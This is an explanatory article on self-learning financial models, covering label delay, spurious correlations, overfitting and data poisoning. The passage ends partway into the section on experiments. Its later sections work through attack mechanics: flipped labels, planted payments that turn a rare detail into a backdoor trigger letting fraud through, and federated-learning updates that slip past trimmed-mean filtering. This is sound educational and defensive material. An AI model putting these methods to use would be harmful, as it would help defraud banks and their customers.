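# Self-learning AI in finance: poisoned data, unexpected data and false patterns

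## How financial models learn from new data

A self-learning model updates its parameters on new data after it enters use, either continuously or through automatic retraining, without a person approving each change. Banks, insurers and trading firms use machine-learning models to catch fraudulent payments, decide on loans, price insurance and forecast markets, and some of these models are self-learning. Updating keeps a model current, but it also allows misleading data to affect later decisions. Someone may have planted false records, or the world may have changed so that an old pattern no longer holds. The model's own past decisions may also have distorted which outcomes the firm sees.

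*Guideline E-23* (2025), the model-risk guideline from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), divides a model into three components: one takes in data, one identifies relationships in the data, and one presents the result. In a self-learning model, the component that identifies relationships keeps changing.

### A card-fraud model retrained every night

In this example, a bank's customers make a million card payments a day, about 1,000 of them fraudulent. A model gives each payment a score, which is the estimated probability that the payment is fraudulent, and the bank blocks any payment that scores above 20%. The figures are invented, and a real model uses far more inputs.

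Let the model look at only three yes-or-no facts: whether the merchant is new to this customer, whether the merchant is abroad, and whether the amount is more than five times what the customer usually spends. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, it computes

total = −8 + 1.5 × (new merchant) + 2.5 × (abroad) + 3 × (large amount)

and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). The numbers −8, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 are the model's parameters. An everyday purchase has a total of −8 and scores about 0.03%. A large payment to a new merchant abroad has a total of −1 and scores 27%, so the bank blocks it.

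Training is the search for good parameter values. It starts from past payments, each with a label that records its outcome, "fraud" or "legitimate". The training program searches for values that give frauds high scores and legitimate payments low ones. It usually measures errors with the log loss, which assigns −ln(p) to each fraud and −ln(1 − p) to each legitimate payment, where p is the payment's score. A fraud that scored 27% adds a loss of 1.3, and one that scored 0.03% adds a loss of 8. The search produces the 2.5 because frauds in the records were more often abroad, not because anyone programmed in a rule that foreign payments are risky.

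One cycle then runs like this:

1. **Score.** A payment request arrives with the amount, the merchant's name and country, and details of the card or phone. Nearly all of this comes from outside the bank, from the merchant, its payment processor or whoever is holding the card.
2. **Block or allow.** The bank compares the score with the 20% threshold, in a fraction of a second.
3. **Dispute.** A customer sees a payment that they did not make and reports it. The merchant may contest the claim, with a delivery record for instance. Both accounts come from outside too.
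4. **Label.** The bank marks the disputed payment "fraud". A payment that draws no complaint becomes "legitimate" by default. A blocked payment never gets as far as a dispute, so the bank has to ask the customer about it or guess.
5. **Retrain.** At night the training program fits the parameters again on the last 90 days, some 90 million records.
6. **Replace.** A script puts the new version into use before morning.

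Suppose customers on holiday in July make many honest payments abroad. These payments lower the parameter for "abroad" from 2.5 to 1.7. The large payment to a new foreign merchant now has a total of −1.8 and scores 14%, so it goes through. The bank would have blocked it a few weeks earlier, and nobody at the bank decided on the change.

In this cycle, a payment is decision-time input while the model scores it, and becomes training data once it has a label and enters the nightly run. False decision-time input can make the decision on that payment wrong, whereas a false training record can shift the model's parameters and so affect every decision until a later version corrects them. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, similarly separates "training and updating" from "deployment and inference", and adds a stage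 for operation, monitoring and feedback. It notes that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels. In the card example, an attacker can add a record to the training data, the basis of data poisoning, just by making a payment, without access to the bank's computers.

### Label delay

Step 4 is the weak point in the cycle because of label delay, the time between a decision and when its true outcome is known. A customer may notice a strange payment the same evening, or only weeks later on a statement, and the bank then has to investigate the claim.

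Suppose that a model misses 800 of the 1,000 frauds committed each day, and that customers report a quarter of the missed frauds within a week, 70% within a month and 95% within two months. Over the past week, the model has missed 5,600 frauds. At least 4,200 of them are labelled "legitimate" in tonight's training data because customers haven't reported them yet.

This matters a lot for new scams. Suppose a certain kind of payment first appears this week and 40% of such payments are fraudulent. If at most a quarter of the frauds have been reported, the training data show a fraud rate of 10% or less. A model that fits those data gives these payments a score of about 10%, and a bank that blocks payments only above a 20% threshold lets them all through.

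The bank could train only on payments more than two months old, whose labels are nearly complete, but then the scam would be missing from the data for two months. It can also get some labels faster by texting customers or having investigators review suspicious payments. But these labels mostly cover payments the model already scored highly, where they are least useful.

Loan outcomes take even longer to arrive. Lenders commonly treat a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days overdue. If a bank lends on 1 January and the first instalment is due on 1 February, a borrower who never pays anything reaches default at the start of May. Most borrowers who default pay for a while first, so a lender may watch a loan for a year or more before treating it as good. Even a credit model that retrains every night would therefore learn mainly from last year's borrowers, whereas a trading model that forecasts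 the price ten seconds ahead has its label ten seconds later. How fast a model can usefully learn depends at least as much on the wait for outcomes as on computing power.

### From frozen models to agents with memories

The frozen model is at one end of the range. Its developers train it once, someone approves it, and its parameters stay fixed until the firm starts a new project to replace it. With scheduled retraining, the firm fits the model again at set intervals, such as every quarter or every night. The model is self-learning if a script puts each new version into use, as in the card example, but not if a person examines each version and decides whether to use it.

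Automatic recalibration changes less. The program adjusts only one or two parameters so that the average score matches the fraud rate the bank observes. If fraud doubles for all kinds of payments, raising the −8 to about −7.3 roughly doubles every low score without changing the order of the payments. This is a mild form of self-learning, since a parameter changes without approval. If the program moves only the 20% threshold, it changes the bank's decisions without changing any of the model's parameters.

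Online learning does away with the nightly batch. The model takes a small step after each labelled record:

new parameter = old parameter + η × (label − score) × input

Here the label is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose η is 0.1 and a customer confirms by text that the blocked payment that scored 27% was genuine. The parameter for "abroad" changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.27) × 1, from 2.5 to about 2.473. One such step barely changes the model, but a few hundred in the same direction change it noticeably.

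In reinforcement learning, the system chooses actions and learns from a reward instead of from labelled examples. A trading firm might use it to sell a large block of shares in pieces, with the reward depending on the price it gets for the whole block. The system gets feedback only on the actions it tries. If the firm trains the system in a simulator and then fixes its parameters, the model is frozen when in use. If the system keeps learning from live orders, it is self-learning, and its own trades affect the prices it learns from.

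Agents built on language models do not fit this scheme well. They can plan steps and use tools, and some also store notes for later. An agent that helps fraud investigators might record that a customer has vouched for a merchant, then retrieve the note a month later and clear a payment because of it. This agent is not a self-learning model by the definition above, because the new data changed its behaviour without changing its parameters.

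That result is open to dispute, and supervisors' wording does not settle it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes advanced models as "learning automatically from new input data", so that their outputs can change over time, and lists learning from feedback among the things agentic systems do. If the test is whether outputs change, the agent with a memory qualifies. OSFI warns that models with "dynamic self-learning" may become prevalent, but its list of key terms does not include the phrase. A firm can apply the narrower test, whether parameters change, by comparing two saved versions of a model. However, that test excludes a system whose stored notes can carry a false pattern from one decision to the next.

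Approval can also be more or less thorough. An employee who clicks "accept" every morning without opening the test results has approved the new version only formally. Outside suppliers complicate approval further because they may update a model that the bank rents. If they do so without notice, the model looks to the bank much like one that changes itself. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) lists model updates among the points firms now focus on when negotiating AI contracts.

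### How widely firms use them

Far more is known about the use of AI in finance than about models that update themselves. The newest British evidence is the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published on 26 October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 58% in 2022. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between editions, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Only 105 firms answered the full set of questions.

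The 86% figure is a poor measure of how common self-learning is. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of the systems firms reported, and the largest area of use was operations and IT. A bank that gives its programmers a coding assistant counts as a user of AI, even if its fraud and credit models have not changed for years.

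FT Longitude, working with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 299 of the 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, but only 36% continuously retrained or updated their models. The share with self-learning models could be even smaller, since a bank that retrains continuously may still have a person approve each version. The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the subject, and the report lists the low figure as one of the banks' shortcomings.

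The use of AI varies by line of business. The Bank of England's April 2025 paper noted that 64% of firms in the 2024 British survey were using AI for fraud detection or planned to. Insurers widely used AI-based models in pricing and underwriting. The Bank judged AI in credit risk management to be in its infancy overall, although some lenders used gradient-boosted decision trees (models that add up many small sets of yes-or-no rules) to screen and score applicants and to set prices and provisions. Trading firms in highly liquid markets already used decision trees to improve the forecasts behind their rule-based programs. These findings do not show how many of the models retrain without approval.

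The same paper stated that autonomous AI-based trading models did "not yet appear to be in widespread production". Evidence from late 2026 still points that way. In the October survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but DIGIT reports that only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to in the coming year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a Financial Times report of 13 November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026).

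Hong Kong may be a little further along. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports on a survey that the city's securities regulator ran in July and August 2026 among 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates. About 30% of respondents used agentic AI, including for some trading-related activities, with varying human involvement. Those activities could range from drafting research notes to placing orders.

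Officials mostly describe autonomous trading as a future risk. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The British figures, however, concern agents, and a firm can have a self-learning trading model without having an agent. When asked about agents, a firm might not mention a forecasting model that refits itself every night and feeds a conventional rule-based trading program.

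## What makes a correlation spurious

A spurious correlation is an association in the data that will not hold where a firm uses its model, because no stable mechanism produces it. A training program cannot distinguish it from a sound one. In the card-fraud example, the program would have given a high parameter to any feature that happened to correlate with fraud over those 90 days.

Many statisticians use "spurious" more broadly, for any correlation between two things when neither causes the other. A falling barometer does not cause rain, so its correlation with rain is spurious in that sense, yet it forecasts rain well. A bank that wants good forecasts has to worry about the narrower kind, correlations that do not predict reliably. An attacker can plant one, but most arise unintentionally from shared trends, hidden common causes, biased samples or chance.

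### Shared trends

The British statistician George Udny Yule asked in 1926 why time series so often produce what he called nonsense-correlations. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages in England and Wales held in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, and the correlation between them was 0.95. A correlation compares each value with the average of its own series, so two series that start above their averages and end below them will correlate strongly whatever they measure.

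Two unrelated series can appear correlated even if neither has a steady trend. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed this in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974) with simulated random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. Share prices behave roughly like this. Granger and Newbold generated pairs of unrelated walks, each 50 values long, and ran the usual significance test, which should wrongly find a relationship about 5% of the time. It did so for about three quarters of the pairs. The test treats the 50 values as 50 separate pieces of evidence, but a walk that is high at the 20th value is probably still high at the 30th.

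Suppose a bank's app downloads and a share index both rose for ten years. A model that uses their levels would forecast the index from the downloads. The usual remedy is to use changes instead and check whether months with unusually many downloads came before months with unusually high returns. But a model that uses only changes loses information when the levels of two series really are linked. For example, the prices of the same company's shares in London and New York can't drift far apart, because traders would buy the cheaper ones.

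### Hidden causes and biased samples

Suppose a lender finds that 4% of customers who applied on a phone default, compared with 2% of those who applied on a computer. Debt explains the difference. Of the heavily indebted customers, 6% default, compared with 1% of the others, whichever device they use. A price-comparison site has been sending heavily indebted people to the lender's app, so they make up 60% of phone applicants and only 20% of computer applicants.

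A model without data on debt will treat applying by phone as a sign of risk. Suppose the lender then advertises its app to everyone, and the share of phone applicants who are heavily indebted falls to 20%. The default rate among all phone applicants drops to 2%, but the model keeps predicting 4%, perhaps for a year or more, because loan outcomes arrive so late. If the model had included debt as an input, the applicant's device would not have improved its predictions.

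A biased sample can mislead even a model with the right inputs. Suppose a trader tests the rule "buy any share that has lost half its value" on a database that covers only companies that still exist. In it, 70 shares met the rule, and they gained 20% on average over the following year. Another 30 shares met the rule, but their companies went bankrupt and shareholders lost everything, so the average result across all 100 is a loss of 16%. *Black-Box Model Risk in Finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2023) describes a related problem, in which a firm trains a model on one exchange and then uses it on another with slightly different conventions. A lender's own refusals also bias its sample, since it never sees how the people it turned away would have repaid.

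### Butter in Bangladesh

Even without a trend, hidden cause or biased sample, a correlation can appear by chance if a researcher makes enough attempts to find one. Leinweber (1995), in *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*, searched a United Nations database covering 140 countries for something that matched the yearly closing level of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. He settled on butter production in Bangladesh, which "explained" 75% of the variation in the index over about ten years (an R² of 0.75). Adding US butter and cheese production raised R² to 0.95, and adding the sheep populations of both countries raised it to 0.99. The model was useless outside the years he had fitted it to.

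The database held many series and Leinweber had only about ten annual values to match, so some series was bound to fit. The index also rose for most of the period, so other series that grew tended to correlate with it. Each series added to the regression gave it another parameter to fit the same few values.

Leinweber also got a perfect fit with no outside data. He fitted a ten-parameter polynomial to ten yearly closes, using only the year as input. The curve passed through every point but forecast a close of minus 64,311 for 1993, when the index stood at about 445. When he added the new value and fitted again, the fit was still perfect, and the forecast for 1994 was 82,931. A firm that retrains automatically and checks only how well each version fits its training data would have approved both models.

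Cohen and colleagues warn that machine learning makes the problem of spurious correlations worse because models with more inputs can pick up far more relationships. If a firm tests 1,000 useless inputs at the 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance. If it also tests every pair of those inputs, about 25,000 of the almost 500,000 pairs will pass.

### The best of 1,000 strategies without skill

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the return on cash divided by the volatility of that excess return. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the annual ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T. For five years this is 0.45, so luck will often produce a result between −0.45 and 0.45.

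Now suppose a firm tests N independent strategies, none with any skill, and keeps the best. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this kind of selection. The formula for the expected best result, as laid out in the coding tutorial *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), is

expected best ≈ s × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. Z⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For N = 1,000, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 3.09 and 3.38, and their weighted average is 3.26. Multiplying this by 0.45 gives about 1.46.

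| Strategies tried | Expected best, in standard errors | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 |

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 for the US stock market as a whole for 1931–2020. The best of 1,000 worthless strategies would typically appear to have a Sharpe ratio almost three times as high.

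The deflated Sharpe ratio compares a strategy's result with this expected best instead of with zero, and also adjusts for returns that are not normally distributed. Without that second adjustment, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over five years is about 4.5 standard errors above zero, but if it was the best of 1,000, it is only 1.2 above the best result expected from luck alone. The calculation depends on an honest count of the strategies tried, and similar strategies should not count as fully separate trials. A thousand small variations on one trading rule may amount to only a few dozen independent trials.

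Automatic re-selection makes it very hard to count trials. Suppose that every night a trading firm's software fits 20 versions of a model, with different inputs and training periods, and uses the one with the best five-year record. The software's log lists 20 trials, for which the expected best is 0.85. Over 250 trading days, the software makes 5,000 comparisons. The expected best would be 1.65 if these were independent, but each night's five-year record differs from the previous night's by only one day at each end, so the right figure lies between 0.85 and 1.65.

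In practice nobody counts how many strategies have been tried. The software tries new ones without a researcher and deletes the losing versions, and the approval file describes only one model. Testing on data withheld from training does not solve the problem if the software uses the same withheld period every night. Leinweber warned that each reuse of such a sample is a little more data mining. Each new day's data are unseen, but one day is almost useless for estimating a Sharpe ratio.

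### The dispute over published predictors

Academic researchers face the same counting problem because they have searched the same stock-market records for decades. They look for factors, which are characteristics, such as a low price relative to profits, that go with higher returns later. *…and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016), by Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu, catalogued 316 of them. Researchers had usually accepted a factor if its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, was above 2. Chance alone produces a value that far from zero about 5% of the time. The paper argued that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3, because of all the published tests and the unpublished failures behind them. It concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics were probably false.

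Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023). They rebuilt 153 factors and judged that about 82% held up in US data. Most also worked in a dataset covering 93 countries. Their statistical model starts by assuming that a factor earns nothing beyond its exposure to the market, and pulls noisy estimates of any extra return towards zero. The factors fall into 13 themes, and the model treats the success of one factor as evidence for related ones. If one measure of how cheap a stock is predicts returns, for example, other measures of cheapness become more believable.

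Harvey and his co-authors treat every extra test as another chance for a fluke, whereas Jensen and his co-authors argue that many tests of related ideas can strengthen the evidence. The international results are hard to attribute to luck, because researchers had found most of the factors in US data. But stock markets tend to move together, and a factor can replicate without earning enough to cover trading costs. Jensen's co-authors, Kelly and Pedersen, also work with AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that trades on factors.

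*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, 2016) tracked 97 predictors beyond the data in which researchers had found them. Returns fell by 26% in the period after the original sample ended but before publication. They should have fallen much more if most of the predictors had been flukes. This is moderately good news for published factors, but it doesn't help a firm whose software finds a pattern overnight. The stricter standard makes more sense there, because such a pattern usually has no related factors or foreign data to support it.

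### What had the 12,000-feature model learned?

Forecasters have traditionally used as few parameters as they can, for fear of fitting noise. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou rejected this rule in *The Virtue of Complexity* (2022), pointing to successful language models with billions of parameters. They tested the idea on the US stock market in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), published in the *Journal of Finance*. Bloomberg's *AQR's 'Hard to Believe' Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025) reported a backlash from investors and academics.

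In one version of the test, the model starts with 15 inputs, including interest rates, dividend yields and last month's market return. It turns them into 12,000 "features" by taking sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs. Each month, the training program fits 12,000 parameters to the last 12 months of returns, and the strategy invests in the market in proportion to the model's forecast. The strategy made money in months outside the training data, even though the model had 1,000 parameters for each observation.

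*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) shows that, with so many features, such a model's forecast is approximately a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns. The weights depend on how closely the 15 inputs in each past month resemble today's. The basic measure of resemblance is exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between the two sets of inputs. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1.

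Most of the inputs change slowly, so the month most similar to the current one is usually the latest. The model therefore puts most weight on recent returns and buys after the market has risen, a strategy called momentum. When the inputs are volatile, even recent months differ from the current one, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions. Nagel argues that the method produces these weights whether or not momentum is profitable.

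He tested this in three ways. First, he built a simple rule with weights that decline steadily over 12 months and shrink when the inputs are volatile. The large model's return beyond its exposure to the market had a t-statistic of 2.42, which fell to 0.95 once he accounted for the simple rule. Next, he altered the return data so that falls tended to follow rises. A model that learned from returns should have switched to betting against recent rises, but this one kept the same positive weights and lost money. Finally, he removed most of the predictive information from the inputs but kept their slow movement, and the model did almost as well as before.

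The altered-returns test is the most convincing of the three because it distinguishes a model that has learned a pattern from one that happens to match it. It does not rule out that large models can learn about returns. Nagel notes that with a very long training period, the same method could search decades of data for months that resembled the present.

Guo and colleagues found something similar when they refitted the model with a constant term. With the original study's best setting, the strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a strategy that used only the average return over the past 12 months. They also replaced the real inputs with inputs from randomly chosen stretches of history, and about two thirds of the resulting models had a higher Sharpe ratio than the one with real inputs. Leinweber had recommended a similar check, in which researchers use the same procedure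 to build a model on random data and worry if it performs as well as their own.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. A further argument comes from Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, who hold that measured performance understates how predictable returns really are, because any model with many parameters also fits some noise. They derive the bound

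true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

where L depends on the inputs and the fitting method and measures how much noise the model must absorb. If measured R² is zero and L is 0.25, true R² must be at least 0.20. For the US market they estimate that at least 20% of the variation in returns is predictable, although the best models achieve only 1–2% at the monthly horizon. This is a very large claim. The derivation assumes that the random part of returns has the same spread every month, whereas real markets have calm and turbulent periods. And even if returns are that predictable, it doesn't follow that the 12,000-feature model found the pattern.

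*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) takes a middle position, comparing models of this type with a forecast that is always zero. If the relation between inputs and returns changes after training, the model needs a stronger signal to beat that forecast. A large enough penalty on big parameters can usually restore its advantage, and portfolios built this way outperformed a simple strategy in Laguerre's tests. AQR itself does not recommend searching indiscriminately for patterns. One heading in its paper *Can Machines Time Markets* (Cao, Hecht and colleagues, 2024) reads "The Virtue of Complexity Is Not a License for Data Mining".

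### Relations that end and proxies that last

Guo and colleagues found that investing according to the 12-month average beat the market from 1931 to 1974, with a t-statistic of 3.00 for the extra return. From 1975 to 2020, the t-statistic was 0.93. Momentum in the whole market may have been real and then ended, or it may have been luck all along, and nobody can rerun 1931–1974 to find out which.

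In the late 1990s, US exchanges quoted most shares in sixteenths of a dollar, so the gap between buying and selling prices was normally at least 6.25 cents. A model that relied on this minimum had learned a real pattern produced by a known rule. The pattern ended in 2001, when the exchanges finished switching to decimal prices. This kind of change is called drift, and retraining the model on newer data can fix the problem. If the model had instead learned a chance pattern, retraining may only replace it with another one.

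A good proxy, by contrast, can keep predicting an outcome for years without causing it. People who are short of money often apply to several lenders, and they also default more. The applications don't cause the defaults, but they predict them as long as people in difficulty keep applying for credit. The phone in the earlier example was also a proxy for a hidden cause, but its link to debt came from one website's referrals, and the lender's own advertising broke that link.

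### Does it matter why a correlation holds?

Many practitioners would say that a firm doesn't need to know why a pattern holds, because it makes money from accurate forecasts. It can measure accuracy on data the model has not seen, and retrain the model if accuracy falls. Requiring an explanation for every pattern would also mean giving up some good forecasts, since nobody fully understands markets or borrowers.

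Forecasts are enough for some decisions. A bank choosing which payments to investigate needs to know which are likely to be fraudulent, not why. But a lender that sets credit limits needs to know what changing a limit would do. Its records may show that customers with high limits rarely default, but only because it gave high limits to safe customers. If it raised everyone's limit to reduce defaults, defaults would probably increase.

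Whether a firm can rely on measured accuracy depends on how many outcomes it sees and how soon. A model that forecasts prices ten seconds ahead gets thousands of new results a day, so a useless pattern should show up fast. A monthly strategy is much harder to check. If its true Sharpe ratio fell from 1 to 0, someone who watched only its returns would need about four years before the drop was as large as two standard errors. Being able to retrain the model helps little if the firm loses money for four years first.

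Acting on a forecast can also destroy the pattern behind it. Suppose a share rises by 1% on the first Monday of each month. Traders who notice will buy on the Friday before, which moves the rise to Friday, and then others will buy on Thursday. McLean and Pontiff found that returns from published predictors were 58% lower after publication, compared with the 26% drop before it, and they attributed the difference to investors who had read the research. Borrowers and criminals adapt too. If applicants learn that a lender counts recent credit applications, they may wait until the loan is approved before applying elsewhere.

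So the argument works best for a firm that gets outcomes quickly, has plenty of them and barely affects what it forecasts. For other firms, knowing why a correlation holds helps them anticipate what could break it. But people can invent a reason for almost anything. Leinweber pointed out that a model based on interest rates and economic growth could be just as worthless as his butter model while sounding far more sensible. An explanation is more useful if it leads to another prediction that could turn out wrong. If credit applications predict default because the applicants are short of money, the same applicants should be falling behind on their phone bills, which the lender can check.

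## Data poisoning: corrupting what a model is trained on

In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds training data so that a model learns something that serves the attacker. The attacker can create a misleading correlation or weaken a sound one, and the firm's own training program then builds the change into the model.

### Goal, knowledge and access

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. In what it calls an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to make as many errors as possible. In an integrity attack, the attacker wants particular errors, such as the approval of certain loans, while every other decision stays normal. A saboteur might use an availability attack to make a fraud model useless, but a thief would prefer an integrity attack, because a bank that notices a broken model will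 replace it.

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the inputs, the learning method and the trained parameters. A black-box attacker, as Jagielski and colleagues use the term, knows the inputs and the method but has to collect similar data elsewhere. Most outsiders know less, since banks don't publish the inputs to their fraud models.

Capability means how many records the attacker can add or change, and which parts of each record they control. The attacker in the 2018 paper adds complete records and chooses both the inputs and the outcome, within the normal range of the data. A card customer has much less freedom, because they pick the merchant and the amount but the bank assigns the label.

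These pieces fit into a problem with two levels:

attacker: choose the records P that maximise W(θ*)

firm: θ* = the parameters θ that minimise L(D + P, θ)

Here D is the clean training data and L is the training loss, such as the log loss in the card-fraud example. The firm fits its model to D and P together without knowing P is there, and gets the parameters θ*. W is the attacker's score for the resulting model. For a saboteur, W could be the model's error on clean records. For a thief, it could be the value of the frauds that get through, minus the cost of planting the records.

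The attacker has to choose the planted records before the model is trained and predict how they will affect it, which could mean retraining the model for every set of records under consideration. Jagielski and colleagues shortened the search by using calculus to work out how a small change to one planted record would alter the trained model's error. They changed the record in the direction that increased the error, retrained the model and repeated the process. On a sample of loan data, this took 160 seconds on average for one type of model.

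They also tested attackers who had a substitute dataset instead of the real training data. On the loan data, these attackers caused errors within about 11% of those caused by attackers with the real data, and sometimes slightly larger ones. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) introduced another attack that needs only a substitute dataset. Keeping the training data secret is therefore weak protection against someone who knows the inputs and the learning method.

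### Flipped labels

Label flipping changes the recorded outcome and leaves the rest of the record alone. Suppose the card bank's 90 million training records include 10,000 large payments to new merchants abroad, 2,700 of them fraudulent. An attacker changes 1,000 of those labels, about 0.001% of all the records, from "fraud" to "legitimate". The recorded fraud rate for the group falls from 27% to 17%, and a model that fits this group closely will let such payments through, because the bank blocks only payments that score above 20%.

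An employee with access to the database could do this. An outsider has to go through the dispute process. A customer can change a label from "legitimate" to "fraud" by falsely disputing an honest payment. Hiding a real fraud is much harder, because the cardholder has a strong reason to report it.

### Altered features and added records

An attacker can also alter the inputs instead of the labels. If the attacker changes the merchant's country from foreign to domestic on many fraud records, the recorded link between foreign payments and fraud weakens, and the next training run lowers the parameter for "abroad".

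Data poisoning is easy to confuse with feeding false inputs to a trained model, which a later section covers. In a 2016 attack by Alfeld and colleagues on natural-gas price forecasts, the adversary changes some of the recent values that a fixed model uses to make its forecast. The model then uses its own forecasts as inputs for later ones, so a small early change grows. Zeng and colleagues class this attack as feature poisoning, but it uses false input at decision time and is not data poisoning, because the model's parameters never change.

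An attacker can add records without access to existing data. The attacker makes real payments, files claims or takes out loans, and the firm records and labels them as usual. These records can all be accurate, in which case checking whether each one is true would find nothing wrong. They still mislead the model because the attacker has chosen which events take place, much as a database that covers only surviving companies misleads a trader.

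### Backdoors

A backdoor is a planted association that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present. Suppose the card-fraud model has a fourth yes-or-no input for some rare detail of a payment. The input's parameter is zero because the detail has been unrelated to fraud. Only two fraudulent payments in the last 90 days had this detail.

Attackers now make 250 honest payments with the rare detail, all of them large payments abroad to familiar merchants. The model scores each one at 7.6%. At that rate, about 19 of the 250 would be frauds, but none are. The training program can reduce its loss by lowering the parameter for the rare detail to about −2.4. A large payment abroad to a new merchant used to score 27%. With the rare detail, it now scores about 3% and goes through.

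The rare detail has become a trigger, and its link to honest payments is a spurious correlation that someone planted. The detail doesn't make a payment safe, and the correlation will stop holding as soon as the attackers start stealing. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, also describe a trigger as "spuriously associated" with the attacker's chosen label. They stamped a small white square on 5–20% of their training images of handwritten digits or clothing and gave all the stamped images the same label. The models then assigned that label to 97–100% of test images with the square. Accuracy on ordinary images usually changed by less than one percentage point.

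The number of records an attacker needs depends heavily on how common the trigger is. If 500 frauds in the bank's records had the detail instead of two, the same 250 payments would lower the parameter only to about −0.04, and the attackers would need about 3,000 payments to bring the 27% score below the threshold. The millions of payments without the detail make almost no difference, because they don't show whether the detail is linked to fraud.

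A backdoor in a self-learning fraud model also weakens with use, whereas a frozen model would keep it until someone replaced the model. Suppose the attackers make 40 fraudulent payments with the trigger, and customers report them at the pace assumed in the first section. After a week, the bank has ten reports, and retraining raises the parameter to about −1.1, but the trigger still works. After a month, the bank has 28 reports, the parameter is close to zero, and the bank blocks these payments again.

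Some financial models would get much weaker feedback. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which adding small patterns to training photographs planted a backdoor in a face-recognition model, which worked close to 100% of the time. A bank that uses face recognition for logins may treat a successful login as proof that the customer was genuine. If the bank then adds the login photograph to its training data, each use of the backdoor would strengthen the backdoor.

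### Models that several banks train together

Banks could detect more fraud by learning from one another's records, but privacy law and commercial secrecy limit what they can share. In federated learning, a central server sends the shared model's current parameters to every bank. Each bank trains the model on its own records and sends back only its proposed changes. The server averages these changes, updates the model and begins another round.

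Suppose ten banks share a card-fraud model in which the parameter for "abroad" is 2.5. Nine banks propose changes to it that average +0.02, and the tenth, which an attacker controls, proposes −2. The average change is (9 × 0.02 − 2) / 10, or about −0.18, so the parameter falls to 2.32 at all ten banks.

The server could drop the highest and lowest proposals and average the rest, a method called the trimmed mean. An attacker can respond by staying within the range of the honest proposals and pushing the average a little in every round. Zeng and colleagues describe some attacks that steer the whole update, others that change only a few influential parameters, and others that plant a backdoor. They call the underlying weakness "data availability without data visibility", since the server uses updates computed from the banks' data but may not inspect the data.

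Honest banks also differ from one another. A bank with many business travellers might propose an unusual change for "abroad" because foreign payments really are safer among its customers. If the server strictly filters out unusual changes, it loses the information that made joint training worthwhile.

A criminal can corrupt a member bank's proposal without controlling the bank, by planting records in the data from which the bank honestly computes it. Averaging the proposals dilutes the effect but also spreads it to banks where the criminal has no account.

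### What the financial experiments found

In their survey, Zeng and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that flipping a small share of labels can do severe damage in finance. The figures in the original papers are weaker evidence than the survey suggests.

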